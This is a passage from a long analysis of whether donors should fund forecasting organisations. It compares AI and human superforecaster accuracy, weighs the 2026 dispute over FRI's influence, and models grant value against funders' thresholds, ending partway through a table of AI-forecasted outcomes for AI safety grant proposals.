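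In October 2025 superforecasters still had a clear lead over the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. In April, the best AI's error on those questions had been about 50% larger than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

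FRI's superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between question sets. That adjustment becomes less reliable every year. FRI planned a new human round for autumn 2026, but no result has turned up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports one superforecaster's objection that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, only require looking things up. Good Judgment has an obvious interest here because it works with superforecasters for a living, but these objections are reasonable.

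A funder may care more about whether forecasters can improve on existing market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this for ForecastBench's entrants, which were given market prices with the questions. By August, 442 of the 527 entrants tested had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number tested, none had clearly done better, though the superforecasters' median and one Cassi system came close. Where a good market price exists, neither superforecasters nor AI systems have been shown to add much to it.

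Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It has its paid professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bots' score as a team, with a negative score meaning that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
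|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In Metaculus's public summer competition, which ended in September, bots came first, second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the competition's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that its questions run for only about four months.

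A funder should assume that the best AI systems are about as good as expert human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers. It should not assume this for the average bot, or for questions about 2040.

### What cheap AI forecasts do to a human organisation

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That could remove most of the case for paying people to answer ordinary questions. In the earlier example of a funder able to move $30 million, an organisation was worth 960,000 units a year when 40% of what it supplied was new to the funder. If AI forecasts cut that share to 10%, the organisation is worth 240,000 units a year and no longer comes close to covering its $1 million cost.

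The same low price makes a good question more valuable. FRI's search for informative questions produced 75, but its superforecasters examined only 13 of them carefully. Forecasts on all 75 would cost $750,000 at $10,000 each, but an AI system could produce them for a few hundred dollars. An organisation that is good at finding decision cruxes could afford to test far more candidates for each client.

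The questions still need to be chosen carefully. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system was asked about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, and after five minutes it gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. That forecast is of limited use to a donor, because a fall of a quarter might easily justify the grant, and the donor would also need to know how much its own money changed the odds. The system's answer also noted that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to tell whether the forecast was right.

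Testing the AI systems may be the more valuable job. A funder with a prior of 0.5 that treats a 70% accurate forecaster as infallible loses 0.125 units per dollar. A test that prevented this mistake would be worth 3.75 million units to a funder that can move $30 million. ForecastBench tests AI systems on short-range questions. A donor considering FRI today should probably give more weight to such tests, and less to new panels answering questions that an AI system could answer.

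There are almost no tests of forecasting accuracy on the questions that matter most to funders. FRI's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and that a better measure was some months away. They have also begun using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test forecasts of cause and effect. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with a real election. It is uncertain whether skill at the game carries over to policy.

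Asking the systems to adopt a different outlook doesn't seem to fix their forecasts of AI progress. When told to reason as someone who expects AI to advance quickly, they apparently raise all their AI estimates without working out the consequences.

### Rare events, long horizons and conditions that never occur

A funder can discount a forecast by moving only part of the way towards it.

*New probability = trust × forecast + (1 − trust) × prior*

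Trust is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a funder gives the forecast when averaging it with its prior. This average is only a rough substitute for working out how likely the forecast would be in each state of the world, but it shows how much trust a funder needs before changing a grant. If the prior is 0.5, the forecast is 0.1, and the funder would change its grant only at a probability below 0.2, it should do so only if it can justify trust above 0.75.

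**Rare events** leave almost no track record by which to judge a forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events. If that figure is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 3%, there is still a 5% chance that none happens, so seeing no events in 100 questions only just rules out a risk three times as high. The Brier score helps little, because someone who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00008.

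The funder should therefore be slow to accept a very low estimate when serious people give a much higher one. If it gives three quarters of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and a quarter to the AI experts' 3%, the weighted average is about 1%, nearly three times the superforecasters' figure. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights gives about 0.6%. If the grant depends on which method the funder uses, it can't decide from the forecasts alone.

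**Long horizons** are a reason to expect less accuracy from forecasts. Research published in 2015 by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but it extends the horizon by only eight months. Nobody yet has a comparable record for AI systems over several years, though researchers might one day build one by training an AI only on old data and testing its forecasts of the decades since.

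Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time at one year, and the funder guesses that this falls to 60% at ten years. For a funder with a prior of 0.2, the forecast's value halves from 0.16 to 0.08 per dollar. With a prior of 0.3, it falls from 0.065 to zero, because a forecast of low risk no longer brings the funder's probability below its break-even point. The funder should therefore recalculate the value using the lower accuracy rather than simply halve the one-year value, which would overstate what the ten-year forecast is worth at a prior of 0.3.

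**Conditional forecasts** can't be scored when the condition fails. If forecasters estimate the effects of ten possible AI laws and a legislature passes one, nine of the forecasts will never be scored. The law that passes may also be unusual, so an accurate forecast of its effects is weak evidence that the other nine were accurate. Unless the forecasters have a separate track record on conditional questions, the funder should assume they are less accurate on these than on ordinary ones, and act on a conditional forecast only if the decision would still be right with some error in the forecast. In the earlier example, forecasters estimated that a treaty would lower the probability of high AI risk to 0.10. Even if that estimate were almost ten percentage points too low, the funder would still be right to move its money to global health once countries signed.

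A funder paying for advocacy for the treaty needs to discount the forecasts more heavily, because they do not isolate the treaty's effect. The forecasters put the probability of high risk at 0.10 with the treaty and 0.54 without it, a difference of 44 points. Part of that difference may arise because countries are more likely to sign when they are already cautious and the danger is lower. If that explains half of it, the treaty itself lowers the probability by only 22 points, and advocacy for it is worth half as much as the conditional forecasts suggest.

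## Judging whether forecasts change decisions

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* warns that a more accurate forecasting method won't necessarily lead to better policy, because policymakers often ignore predictions. The earlier valuation of an organisation at 960,000 units a year assumed that the funder used the forecast in half of its decisions. If the funder uses it in only a tenth, the organisation is worth 192,000 units a year, far below its cost of $1 million.

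### Testing a claim of influence

To check whether a forecast changed a decision, a funder has to name the decision, work out what the decision-maker would have done without the forecast, and value the difference.

*Credit for a forecast = value of the better choice × increase in the chance of making it*

Suppose a committee has $5 million to give and thinks the chance of high AI risk is 0.2. A forecast raises the committee's estimate to 0.37, and it chooses an AI grant over a global health grant. At the new estimate, the AI grant yields 1.42 units per dollar and the global health grant yields 1, so choosing the AI grant is worth an extra 2.1 million units. But if the committee had a 60% chance of choosing the AI grant without the forecast, the forecasters deserve credit for only 40% of that gain, or 840,000 units.

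The funder should value the choice based on what the committee had reason to believe when it chose. Even if AI risk later turns out to be low, A was still the better choice on the evidence available then.

### The case against funding forecasts

Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote the post that started the 2026 dispute over forecasting grants, wants donors to stop paying for forecasting. He would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful, because he was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year.

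He thinks forecasting's supporters, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, had a tool they liked and went looking for a problem it could solve. He estimates past spending at nearly $100 million, which he thinks should have been enough to produce visible results. For other causes, he can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and laws on AI that have passed or nearly passed. He knows of almost no case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about.

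Abramovitch also considers the defence that funding forecasting was hits-based giving, in which a funder makes risky grants and expects a few big successes to make up for many failures. He replies that this strategy requires funders to stop making bets that don't succeed. He suspects that forecasting grants continue because forecasting has become part of the community's culture, and because it is fun and feels productive.

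His comparison with AI laws slightly favours the laws, because showing that a grant caused a law is about as hard as showing that a forecast changed a policy. The cultural explanation may be true, but people can enjoy something that is also useful. His demand for results is reasonable, though, and his rule about failed bets is right if the funder can tell which bets have failed.

### Rosenberg's reply

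Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, disclosed his conflict of interest and said he shared many of these concerns. Abramovitch replied that it is hard to persuade someone whose job depends on not being persuaded, and that Rosenberg should assume he overrates forecasting.

Rosenberg responded to the charge that forecasting is a tool in search of a problem with the example of AI's effects on the economy. Governments will probably spend billions of dollars responding to these effects, and economists have great influence over how they spend it. If forecasters record now what economists and other groups expect, officials can later see whom to trust. The example starts from a real problem, but the record is useful only if officials consult it and change their advisers or plans.

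Rosenberg said that most of the evidence about particular decisions was confidential. He gave several examples in general terms, which are listed below with the public evidence for each.

| Claimed influence | Does the public know which decision changed? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need | No | Rosenberg's statement |
| Interest from senior US national-security officials in FRI's tests of AI forecasters | No | Rosenberg's statement |
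| Research that Coefficient Giving commissioned to inform its grants | No | Rosenberg's statement |
| Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI benchmarks | Yes | The request cites FRI's tournament |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports | No | The citations themselves |

Officials can be interested in a finding without acting on it. Citations are better evidence that people use the work, but a report may cite a forecast to support a conclusion its authors had already reached. A donor could choose ten citations at random and ask each report's authors what they would have written without FRI's figures.

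Rosenberg also argued that forecasts of AI timelines have influenced many people's careers. His examples include the AI 2027 scenario and a prediction by the head of Anthropic, neither of which came from a panel or tournament like FRI's. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, said he was much more excited about work like AI 2027 than about collecting many people's quick probabilities, because the main value of such work comes from deep thinking and new frameworks. Lifland also has an interest, since his group wrote AI 2027. But if he is right, these career changes are weak evidence of a forecasting panel's value.

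Rosenberg thinks the fairest comparison is with organisations that measure things for everyone's benefit, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, or with think tanks. Their influence is also diffuse and hard to trace. Abramovitch replied that such influence can be measured, though with difficulty, and that many organisations have diffuse benefits, so this is no reason to choose FRI over the others. Abramovitch's argument is stronger. Epoch AI, for example, described its engagement with policymakers in an impact report for 2023, according to the blog post *Powerful Predictions*.

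Rosenberg said that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers mostly began in the last few years, and that FRI was just over three years old. The Founders Pledge staff member who doubted the value of more precise calibration agreed that it was too soon to know whether the spending had worked. Abramovitch asked when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up. Rosenberg initially replied without naming a date or result that would count as failure. A donor can name one in the grant agreement, for example by agreeing to renew a three-year grant only if two decisions pass the test above.

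Rosenberg acknowledged several shortcomings in FRI's work. He had been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, and said that identifying which experts to trust would be much more helpful. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the main arguments, ideally by experts who disagree, but this research often doesn't exist. FRI also found fewer experts than he expected who predict that AI will transform the world soon, which makes it harder to test that view against predictions of more gradual change. It still struggles to fit its conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. He said he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

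### The request for AI benchmarks

The best public example of influence is a decision by FRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) announced that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund new benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI agents (systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks) could do work with serious real-world consequences. It closed the request in July 2024, after funding $25 million in grants.

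The published argument for the request cites FRI's tournament. Open Philanthropy noted that the third of participants most worried about AI gave a median 7.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI in 2030 to score about 87% on the mathematics test MATH and 89% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. If both groups expect the same scores, the scores can't show which group is right about the danger.

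The request also cited the best shared crux from FRI's adversarial collaboration, which was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself. The sceptics put the chance at 1%, while the concerned group put it at 28.3%. Open Philanthropy took the sceptics' openness to such a finding as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds.

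The decision has a date and a sum of money, and the funder explains in its own document how the forecasts bear on it. Rosenberg says someone told FRI that the tournament played a role in the request's conception and launch, but he claims only that it "partially inspired" the request.

We don't know what the funder would have done without the tournament. The same document cites other researchers' criticisms of existing benchmarks and says many of the funder's views came from informal conversations with AI researchers. The funder might have issued the request anyway, a few months later or in a slightly different form. Coefficient Giving was also an unusually receptive client, since it says its grantmakers often forecast the outcomes of their own grants, which few ministries do.

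If the benchmark grants did 10% more good than the funder's ordinary AI grants would have done, and the tournament raised the chance of the request by 20 percentage points, the tournament deserves credit for as much good as $500,000 of ordinary grants would do. If the benchmark grants did 50% more good and the tournament raised the chance by 50 points, the credit is $6.25 million. FRI's first large award from Open Philanthropy was about $6.3 million, so this one case could have justified 8% of that award or nearly all of it, depending on the inputs. All four inputs are invented, and nobody outside the funder is well placed to estimate them.

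The benchmarks may also have done some harm. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that they might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later pointed out that at least two of the grants, including one of about $1 million for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton, went to professors who develop AI agents. Open Philanthropy presumably thought its first request for proposals had gone well enough, since it launched a broader one on AI testing in 2025.

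Coefficient Giving cited the tournament, in its companion request on the effects of AI language models, as an example of a project it might support. It said it was especially interested in conditional forecasts. This is also influence, but leading a funder to buy more forecasts does good only if some other decision improves as a result.

The benchmark request is a reason for a donor to pay FRI for work on what people disagree about rather than for another estimate of the risk. The funder used a finding about cruxes, and it didn't have to believe either estimate, 7.5% or 0.01%, to do so.

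### Why crowd forecasts rarely reach decisions

Much of the money has gone to public platforms, where the evidence of influence is weaker. In 2024 Lifland called the platforms that Open Philanthropy had funded, including Metaculus, underwhelming for their cost. He based this on their publicly visible usefulness to important decision-makers, the activity of their users and the quality of the reasoning. He accepted that they might have private influence but was sceptical. He also doubted that the platforms were worth the time people spent on them, and said he had been somewhat addicted himself.

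In an earlier essay, Lifland explained why crowd forecasts so seldom affect decisions. Someone has to write questions whose answers would affect an important decision, forecasters have to answer them well enough to earn trust, and the decision-maker has to be willing to use the answers. He thought the first two steps were failing even where organisations were keen to use the results.

He blamed the incentives in particular. Most platforms gave roughly equal weight to every question, so forecasters climbed the rankings by spending a little time on many questions, even though an important one might need days of research. He spent several months forecasting every Metaculus question due to resolve within a year and a half, and later thought he should have studied a few important ones instead. Forecasters also had a reason not to share their reasoning, because when he explained his, other people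 moved towards his forecast and he lost his advantage.

A well-funded Metaculus tournament on AI progress showed both problems. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters. The organisers required three comments from each person, but most of the comments were short and uninformative. Rethink Priorities had a similar experience with animal welfare questions meant to guide its work. The researcher who wrote the questions also wrote most of the comments.

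Lifland found some possible successes, all involving Covid-19. Metaculus forecasts were reportedly useful to the local government in El Paso, Texas, and a tournament supported decisions at Virginia's health department. Forecasts also went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though he wasn't sure they had any effect. In the first two cases, a public body faced an urgent choice and the questions concerned its own area, which is very different from the usual situation on a forecasting platform.

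Some of his remedies take little effort. Platforms could give more weight to important questions, reward comments that change other people's forecasts, and state which decision depends on each answer. A donor can make the last of these a condition of a grant.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, a company that runs forecasting systems for clients, puts more of the blame on the clients. He says his two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. By his account, clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He has seen managers disregard very accurate forecasts of product demand and cost overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

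His business gives him a reason to believe that the forecasts were fine, but his account is also bad for that business, because it implies that most buyers of forecasts waste their money. He wants donors to fund work on getting forecasts used, such as agreements in which leaders commit in advance to how a forecast will change a decision. He also finds that senior people ignore a bare figure of 63% but will engage with the same forecast when it is part of a description of a few plausible futures.

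His diagnosis and Lifland's can both be right, because Lifland was mostly describing effective altruism organisations, whose staff like numbers, while Cultivate Labs serves large companies and governments. A donor should therefore ask whether the intended user's obstacle is badly chosen questions or a manager who doesn't want to know. More accurate forecasters won't help with either. The advance agreement to act on a forecast addresses both, since a manager can't sign it without first saying what the question is for.

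### Forecasts that make a decision worse

A forecast can change a decision for the worse. In the 2026 discussion, FRI's advice to AI companies on their safety policies drew two criticisms. One was that the policies were poor and the companies would probably have behaved the same without FRI. The other was that FRI might have made them worse. Superforecasters in FRI's tournament gave only a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, which the critic thought absurdly low, and a company that believed them would have less reason to pay for safeguards. The critic admitted that it was hard to tell without more detail.

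FRI replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned AI risks in biology and cybersecurity, and safeguards against them. It said superforecasters and subject experts have tended to agree on those subjects. That largely answers the complaint about the extinction figure, since FRI wasn't advising companies on it. In FRI's published biosecurity study, the median expert thought safeguards could undo most of the extra risk from AI, which also supports the case for them.

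The two groups can agree and still be wrong. In the tournament, both underestimated AI progress, and a company that relied on a shared underestimate could introduce its safeguards too late. A donor should ask FRI whether its advice accounted for the chance that AI would progress faster than its forecasters expected.

A funder can lose a lot by adopting a worse forecast. Suppose the funder with a prior of 0.5 for high AI risk adopts a forecast of 0.1 and moves $5 million from grant A to grant B. If its original probability was better, it loses 0.75 units per dollar, or 3.75 million units. That is more than four times the credit the forecasters earned from the committee at the start of this section.

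A donor can allow for this by assigning probabilities to good and bad influence. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that FRI's advice changed nothing at a company, a 30% chance that it strengthened the safeguards and a 10% chance that it weakened them. If weaker safeguards would do three times as much harm as stronger ones would do good, the expected benefit is zero. The donor would miss this if it counted influential reports without checking whether their influence was good or bad.

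Alarming forecasts can also do damage if they prove wrong. Abramovitch expects AI 2027's most aggressive predictions to fail and to make people who work on AI safety look as though they raised a false alarm. Lifland was also quite worried about this, but unsure how much it would matter. He said that many readers had understood the scenario wasn't a confident prediction of particular dates.

### Weighing evidence the funder cannot see

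A company may have good reasons to keep its safety discussions private, so a donor can't dismiss an organisation's claim to have influenced them just because the details are confidential. But an organisation with no influence could make the same claim. Suppose a donor initially gives a 30% chance that an organisation has changed an important decision. If an organisation that had changed one would say so 90% of the time, and one that hadn't would sincerely say it had 60% of the time, the claim raises the donor's probability only to about 39%.

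Rosenberg says that FRI has mainly shared the details of its cases with its funders and let them judge the value. FRI's largest award in 2025 and the closing of the Forecasting Fund a year later give other donors conflicting evidence about how those funders judged it.

A private review would be more informative. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind after seeing the cases. Suppose a reviewer would confirm 80% of true claims of influence and 10% of false ones. A favourable review would then raise the donor's probability from 39% to about 84%.

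The donor can also calculate what the review is worth. Suppose the organisation wants $1 million, and its work is worth the same as $2 million of other grants if its influence is real and nothing if it isn't. At a 39% chance that the influence is real, the work's expected value is about $780,000, so the donor should decline. With a review, the donor would fund the organisation only after a favourable verdict, which has about a 37% chance, and would then expect a net gain of about $670,000. The review is therefore worth about $250,000, probably much more than a few weeks of an experienced reviewer's time would cost.

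The donor should choose the reviewer and ask for a list of every project over some period, because an organisation that picks its own cases will pick its successes. The reviewer should interview the people who made the decisions as well as the forecasters, and look for drafts or minutes from before the forecast arrived. The published result could be as brief as "we examined twelve projects and found that three changed a decision", which reveals no client's confidential information.

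Eva Vivalt, an economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, proposed that people who work on forecasting pool their evidence across organisations by listing the private projects they know about and roughly estimating their effects. She was confident that the list would include governments and other bodies that together spend more than $100 billion a year, but she expected the vast majority of places interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them. She offered to describe cases privately to an outsider. She declared a conflict of interest, though she isn't paid for this work.

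Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number. Vivalt replied that she meant something one could track, the share of an organisation's spending handled by teams that use forecasts and how far the forecasts change what those teams do. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of the $100 billion. If they make that money do 1% more good, the gain is equivalent to $10 million a year, but if the improvement is 0.01%, the gain is $100,000. We therefore can't tell much from the size of the budgets until someone has estimated the improvement. Vivalt knew of no randomised trials on the subject but was working on one, which could provide a better estimate than anecdotes.

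Rosenberg promised that FRI would publish a fuller account of its impact and how it expects to achieve it. FRI does not appear to have done so as of October 2026. He has said that FRI sets targets for prominent citations and hopes to release more case studies, explaining why it thinks each effect was good. A donor deciding before FRI publishes this material could ask it for the three private cases it considers strongest and three where the client ignored its advice, and give both sets to the same reviewer.

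## Comparing a forecasting organisation with other grants

Even an accurate and useful forecasting organisation can be a worse use of money than the grant it displaces. The last step is therefore to compare its value per dollar with the funder's bar, which is the value per dollar of the best grant the funder would otherwise make.

### Four funders and one request

Suppose a forecasting organisation asks for $3 million. Its forecasts could reach people who decide how to divide $500 million between AI work and global health, the two grants in the running example. If the forecasts inform 10% of those decisions and half of the information in them is new, they affect $25 million. Suppose also that the forecasts are right 70% of the time and that two years pass before anyone acts on them. Assume for now that their users share the funder's views.

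Four invented funders consider the request. The committed funder puts the chance of high AI risk at 0.5 and already prefers AI work. The undecided funder puts it at 0.2, where the two grants look equally good. The hurried funder differs from the undecided one only in expecting grants to matter for just three more years. The half-weight funder has the committed funder's prior but gives future people half as much moral weight, so it prefers global health.

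| Funder | Prior | Moral weight | Years left | Value of the forecasts | Value per dollar of the request | Bar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | Decline |
| Undecided | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | $3.5 million | 1.16 | 1 | Fund |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | $1.3 million | 0.44 | 1 | Decline |
| Half-weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | $1.4 million | 0.45 | 1 | Decline |

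The values are in dollars of global health giving. The committed funder needs more value per dollar from a grant because it would otherwise spend its next dollar on AI work.

Each decision would change if one input changed enough, with the others held fixed.

| Funder | Changes that would each reverse the decision |
|---|---|
| Committed | Prior falls to about 0.2; or moral weight falls to about 0.57; or accuracy rises above 99% |
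| Undecided | Prior leaves the range 0.19 to 0.22; or use falls below 8.7% of decisions; or less than 43% of the information is new; or fewer than 8 years remain |
| Hurried | Use rises to 22.5%; or 8 years remain; or the delay falls to nine months; or accuracy rises to 95% |
| Half-weight | Use rises to about 22%; or accuracy rises to 82%; or moral weight rises to about 0.57 |

To the undecided funder, a free forecast would be worth something at any prior probability of high AI risk between about 0.10 and 0.37, but a $3 million forecast that reaches few decisions is worth its price only between 0.19 and 0.22. Hardly anyone knows their own probability to within two percentage points, so this funder should treat 1.16 against a bar of 1 as a tie.

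The hurried and half-weight funders would most plausibly reverse their decision if more people used the forecasts. The organisation could increase use by working with a few clients who agree in advance to act on the results. This wouldn't help the committed funder, for whom the forecasts have zero value however many people use them.

The committed funder's result depends on the assumption that the forecasts' users share its beliefs. Suppose the users instead put the chance of high AI risk at 0.15, so that without a forecast they would fund global health. By the committed funder's beliefs, half of the forecasts will be "high", and each of those will rightly move the users to AI work, which raises their average yield from 1 to 1.625 per dollar. After the delay, the gain across $25 million is worth $13.5 million, or 4.5 per dollar of the request, well above the bar of 1.75. A committed funder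 can therefore have a good reason to buy forecasts for people who are still undecided. It should then compare the organisation with advocacy, which might persuade the same people for less.

### Prices for reducing existential risk

Real grants don't come with known yields such as 3 and 0.5. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ten ways to decide whether a grant is good enough. He wrote it for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it. In a new introduction, he says he is no longer naive enough to think such work is worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

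He rules out randomised trials, because nobody can run several copies of the world and see which survive. He also advises against scoring grants on a checklist, since a grant with twice the score may not do twice the good. His two clear recommendations are to estimate intermediate results, such as quality-adjusted research papers or contacts with policymakers, and to look for thresholds that would make the decision obvious. For a forecasting organisation, the natural intermediate result is a decision that the forecasts improved.

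Sempere's thresholds are prices for one basis point of existential risk, which is 0.01 percentage points.

| Threshold | Median price per basis point | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | $4.2 million | Fund enthusiastically if the grant is cheaper |
| Technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | Fund if the grant is cheaper |
| Weakest | $3.2 billion | Reject if the grant is dearer |

He gets the ambitious price by assuming that funders spend all their existential-risk money, which he puts at $3–15 billion, and thereby eliminate a risk of 7–30%. The middle price comes from guesses about how much the whole AI safety community has reduced risk and what its people have cost. Those guesses give a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, and SoGive added a note doubting several of them. For the weakest price, he assumes that humanity mobilises 10 to 100 million people for decades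 to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain.

At the middle price, the requested $3 million would have to reduce existential risk by about 0.11 basis points. Sentinel estimates its own effect at 3.5 basis points. If it achieves that with one year of its proposed $1.6 million budget, the price is about $460,000 per basis point, roughly a ninth of the ambitious threshold. Even at the low end of Sentinel's range, 0.4 basis points, the price would be slightly below that threshold. Either Sentinel is one of the best grants available or its estimate is much too high. The second seems more likely, because Sentinel is assessing itself.

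Sempere thinks many people have confused what reducing risk is worth with what a funder should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Published prices for a basis point of risk reduction differ widely for this reason. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $20 billion, apparently as the price at which preventing catastrophe would still beat global health. A commenter with the best available grants in mind suggested $100 million to $1 billion. A donor choosing between a forecasting organisation and an AI safety group needs to know how much to pay for risk reduction, which depends on what else the money could buy.

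### Asking people to compare grants

A funder can also ask people it trusts how many times better one grant is than another. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* illustrates this with the question of how much more valuable Darwin's *Origin of Species* is than a book on intelligent design. Nobody has to define a unit of value first, which makes the method attractive for comparing grants as different as a forecasting panel and a training programme.

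Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, had six researchers compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They mostly agreed on the order but differed widely on how much more valuable one work was than another. The most valuable work was about 100,000 times as valuable as the least in one researcher's estimates, and about four trillion times in another's. The researchers also contradicted themselves. For example, Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Each researcher had spent only an hour or two on the task. One of them, Linch Zhang, said afterwards that he had little intuition for such values, because most of the impact of research depends on whether a few specific consequences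 follow.

A second experiment used actual grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers valued the grants by two methods, and in many cases one person's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's estimates were fairly close. Sempere regards this as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may also agree because of social pressure. Some of the agreement was also due to wide ranges. One participant's range for a grant to Oxford researchers ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost any other estimate.

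For important decisions, Sempere prefers to write out the steps by which a grant might reduce risk. He tried this for GovAI, the AI governance centre that grew out of the Oxford work. He guessed a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and an improvement of five percentage points in the chance of a good outcome. He reported 8.1 basis points using single numbers and 52 using ranges.

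His inputs don't give either figure. The four guesses multiply to 16 basis points, and he seems to have halved that by also multiplying by the initial 50% chance of a good outcome. The averages of his ranges multiply to about 5, so the 52 looks like a misplaced decimal point. Showing the steps is still useful because readers can find these mistakes with a calculator, whereas they couldn't check a researcher's feeling that one grant is 33 times as good as another.

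Comparisons also fail when people disagree about what they are comparing. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, participants debated how much a grant would have to achieve to improve government policy by 5%. One thought 32.5 good explanatory videos would be enough, because he took the government's competence to be close to zero, so a 5% improvement would be easy. He expected any clarification of "5%" to change his answer greatly. "Improving decision-making", the usual aim of a forecasting grant, is similarly ambiguous unless someone specifies which decision.

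### Valuing a platform one question at a time

In *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, Sempere (2021) tried to value a forecasting platform directly. He rated a random 200 of its questions on how close each was to a decision, how well it suited forecasters, and the scale of its subject. He multiplied the three ratings, so a question that couldn't influence any decision scored zero. Most scored low. A question about the women's 100-metre time at the 2024 Olympics was too narrow to affect a decision, and one about whether Israel would recognise Palestine by 2070 concerned an event too large for any reader to influence.

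He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each of the ten best questions were worth $2,000 a year. He scaled this up to the 1,818 questions with more than ten forecasts, assumed that the best questions provide 80% of the value, and got about $225,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy later made platform grants to Metaculus of $3 million in 2023 and $2.75 million in 2024. If the first grant paid for a year's work, each top question would have to be worth about $26,000 a year to justify it on Sempere's method. A question that a health department is waiting on could easily be worth that much, but it is hard to imagine that ten questions in every 200 are. The comparison is harsh on Metaculus, though. The estimate dates from 2021, rests on an invented figure of $2,000, and leaves out any value the platform has for training forecasters or in an emergency such as Covid-19. It also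 relies on the kind of checklist that Sempere advises against in his review of thresholds.

### Forecasting what a donation would do

Forecasters can also predict the results of grants. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a test on 18 AI safety proposals that were open in July 2026. An AI forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of success by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the amount sought or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57. FutureSearch makes and sells the forecaster, so it has an interest in the method looking good.

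A project counted as successful if a named outsider did something public that took substantial money or effort and relied on the project's new work. Here are five of the proposals, with each one's gain divided by the amount it requested.

| Proposal | Outcome | Sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
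| AI Futures Project | Governments use its new materials in two official settings | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | 2.0 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its new research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |
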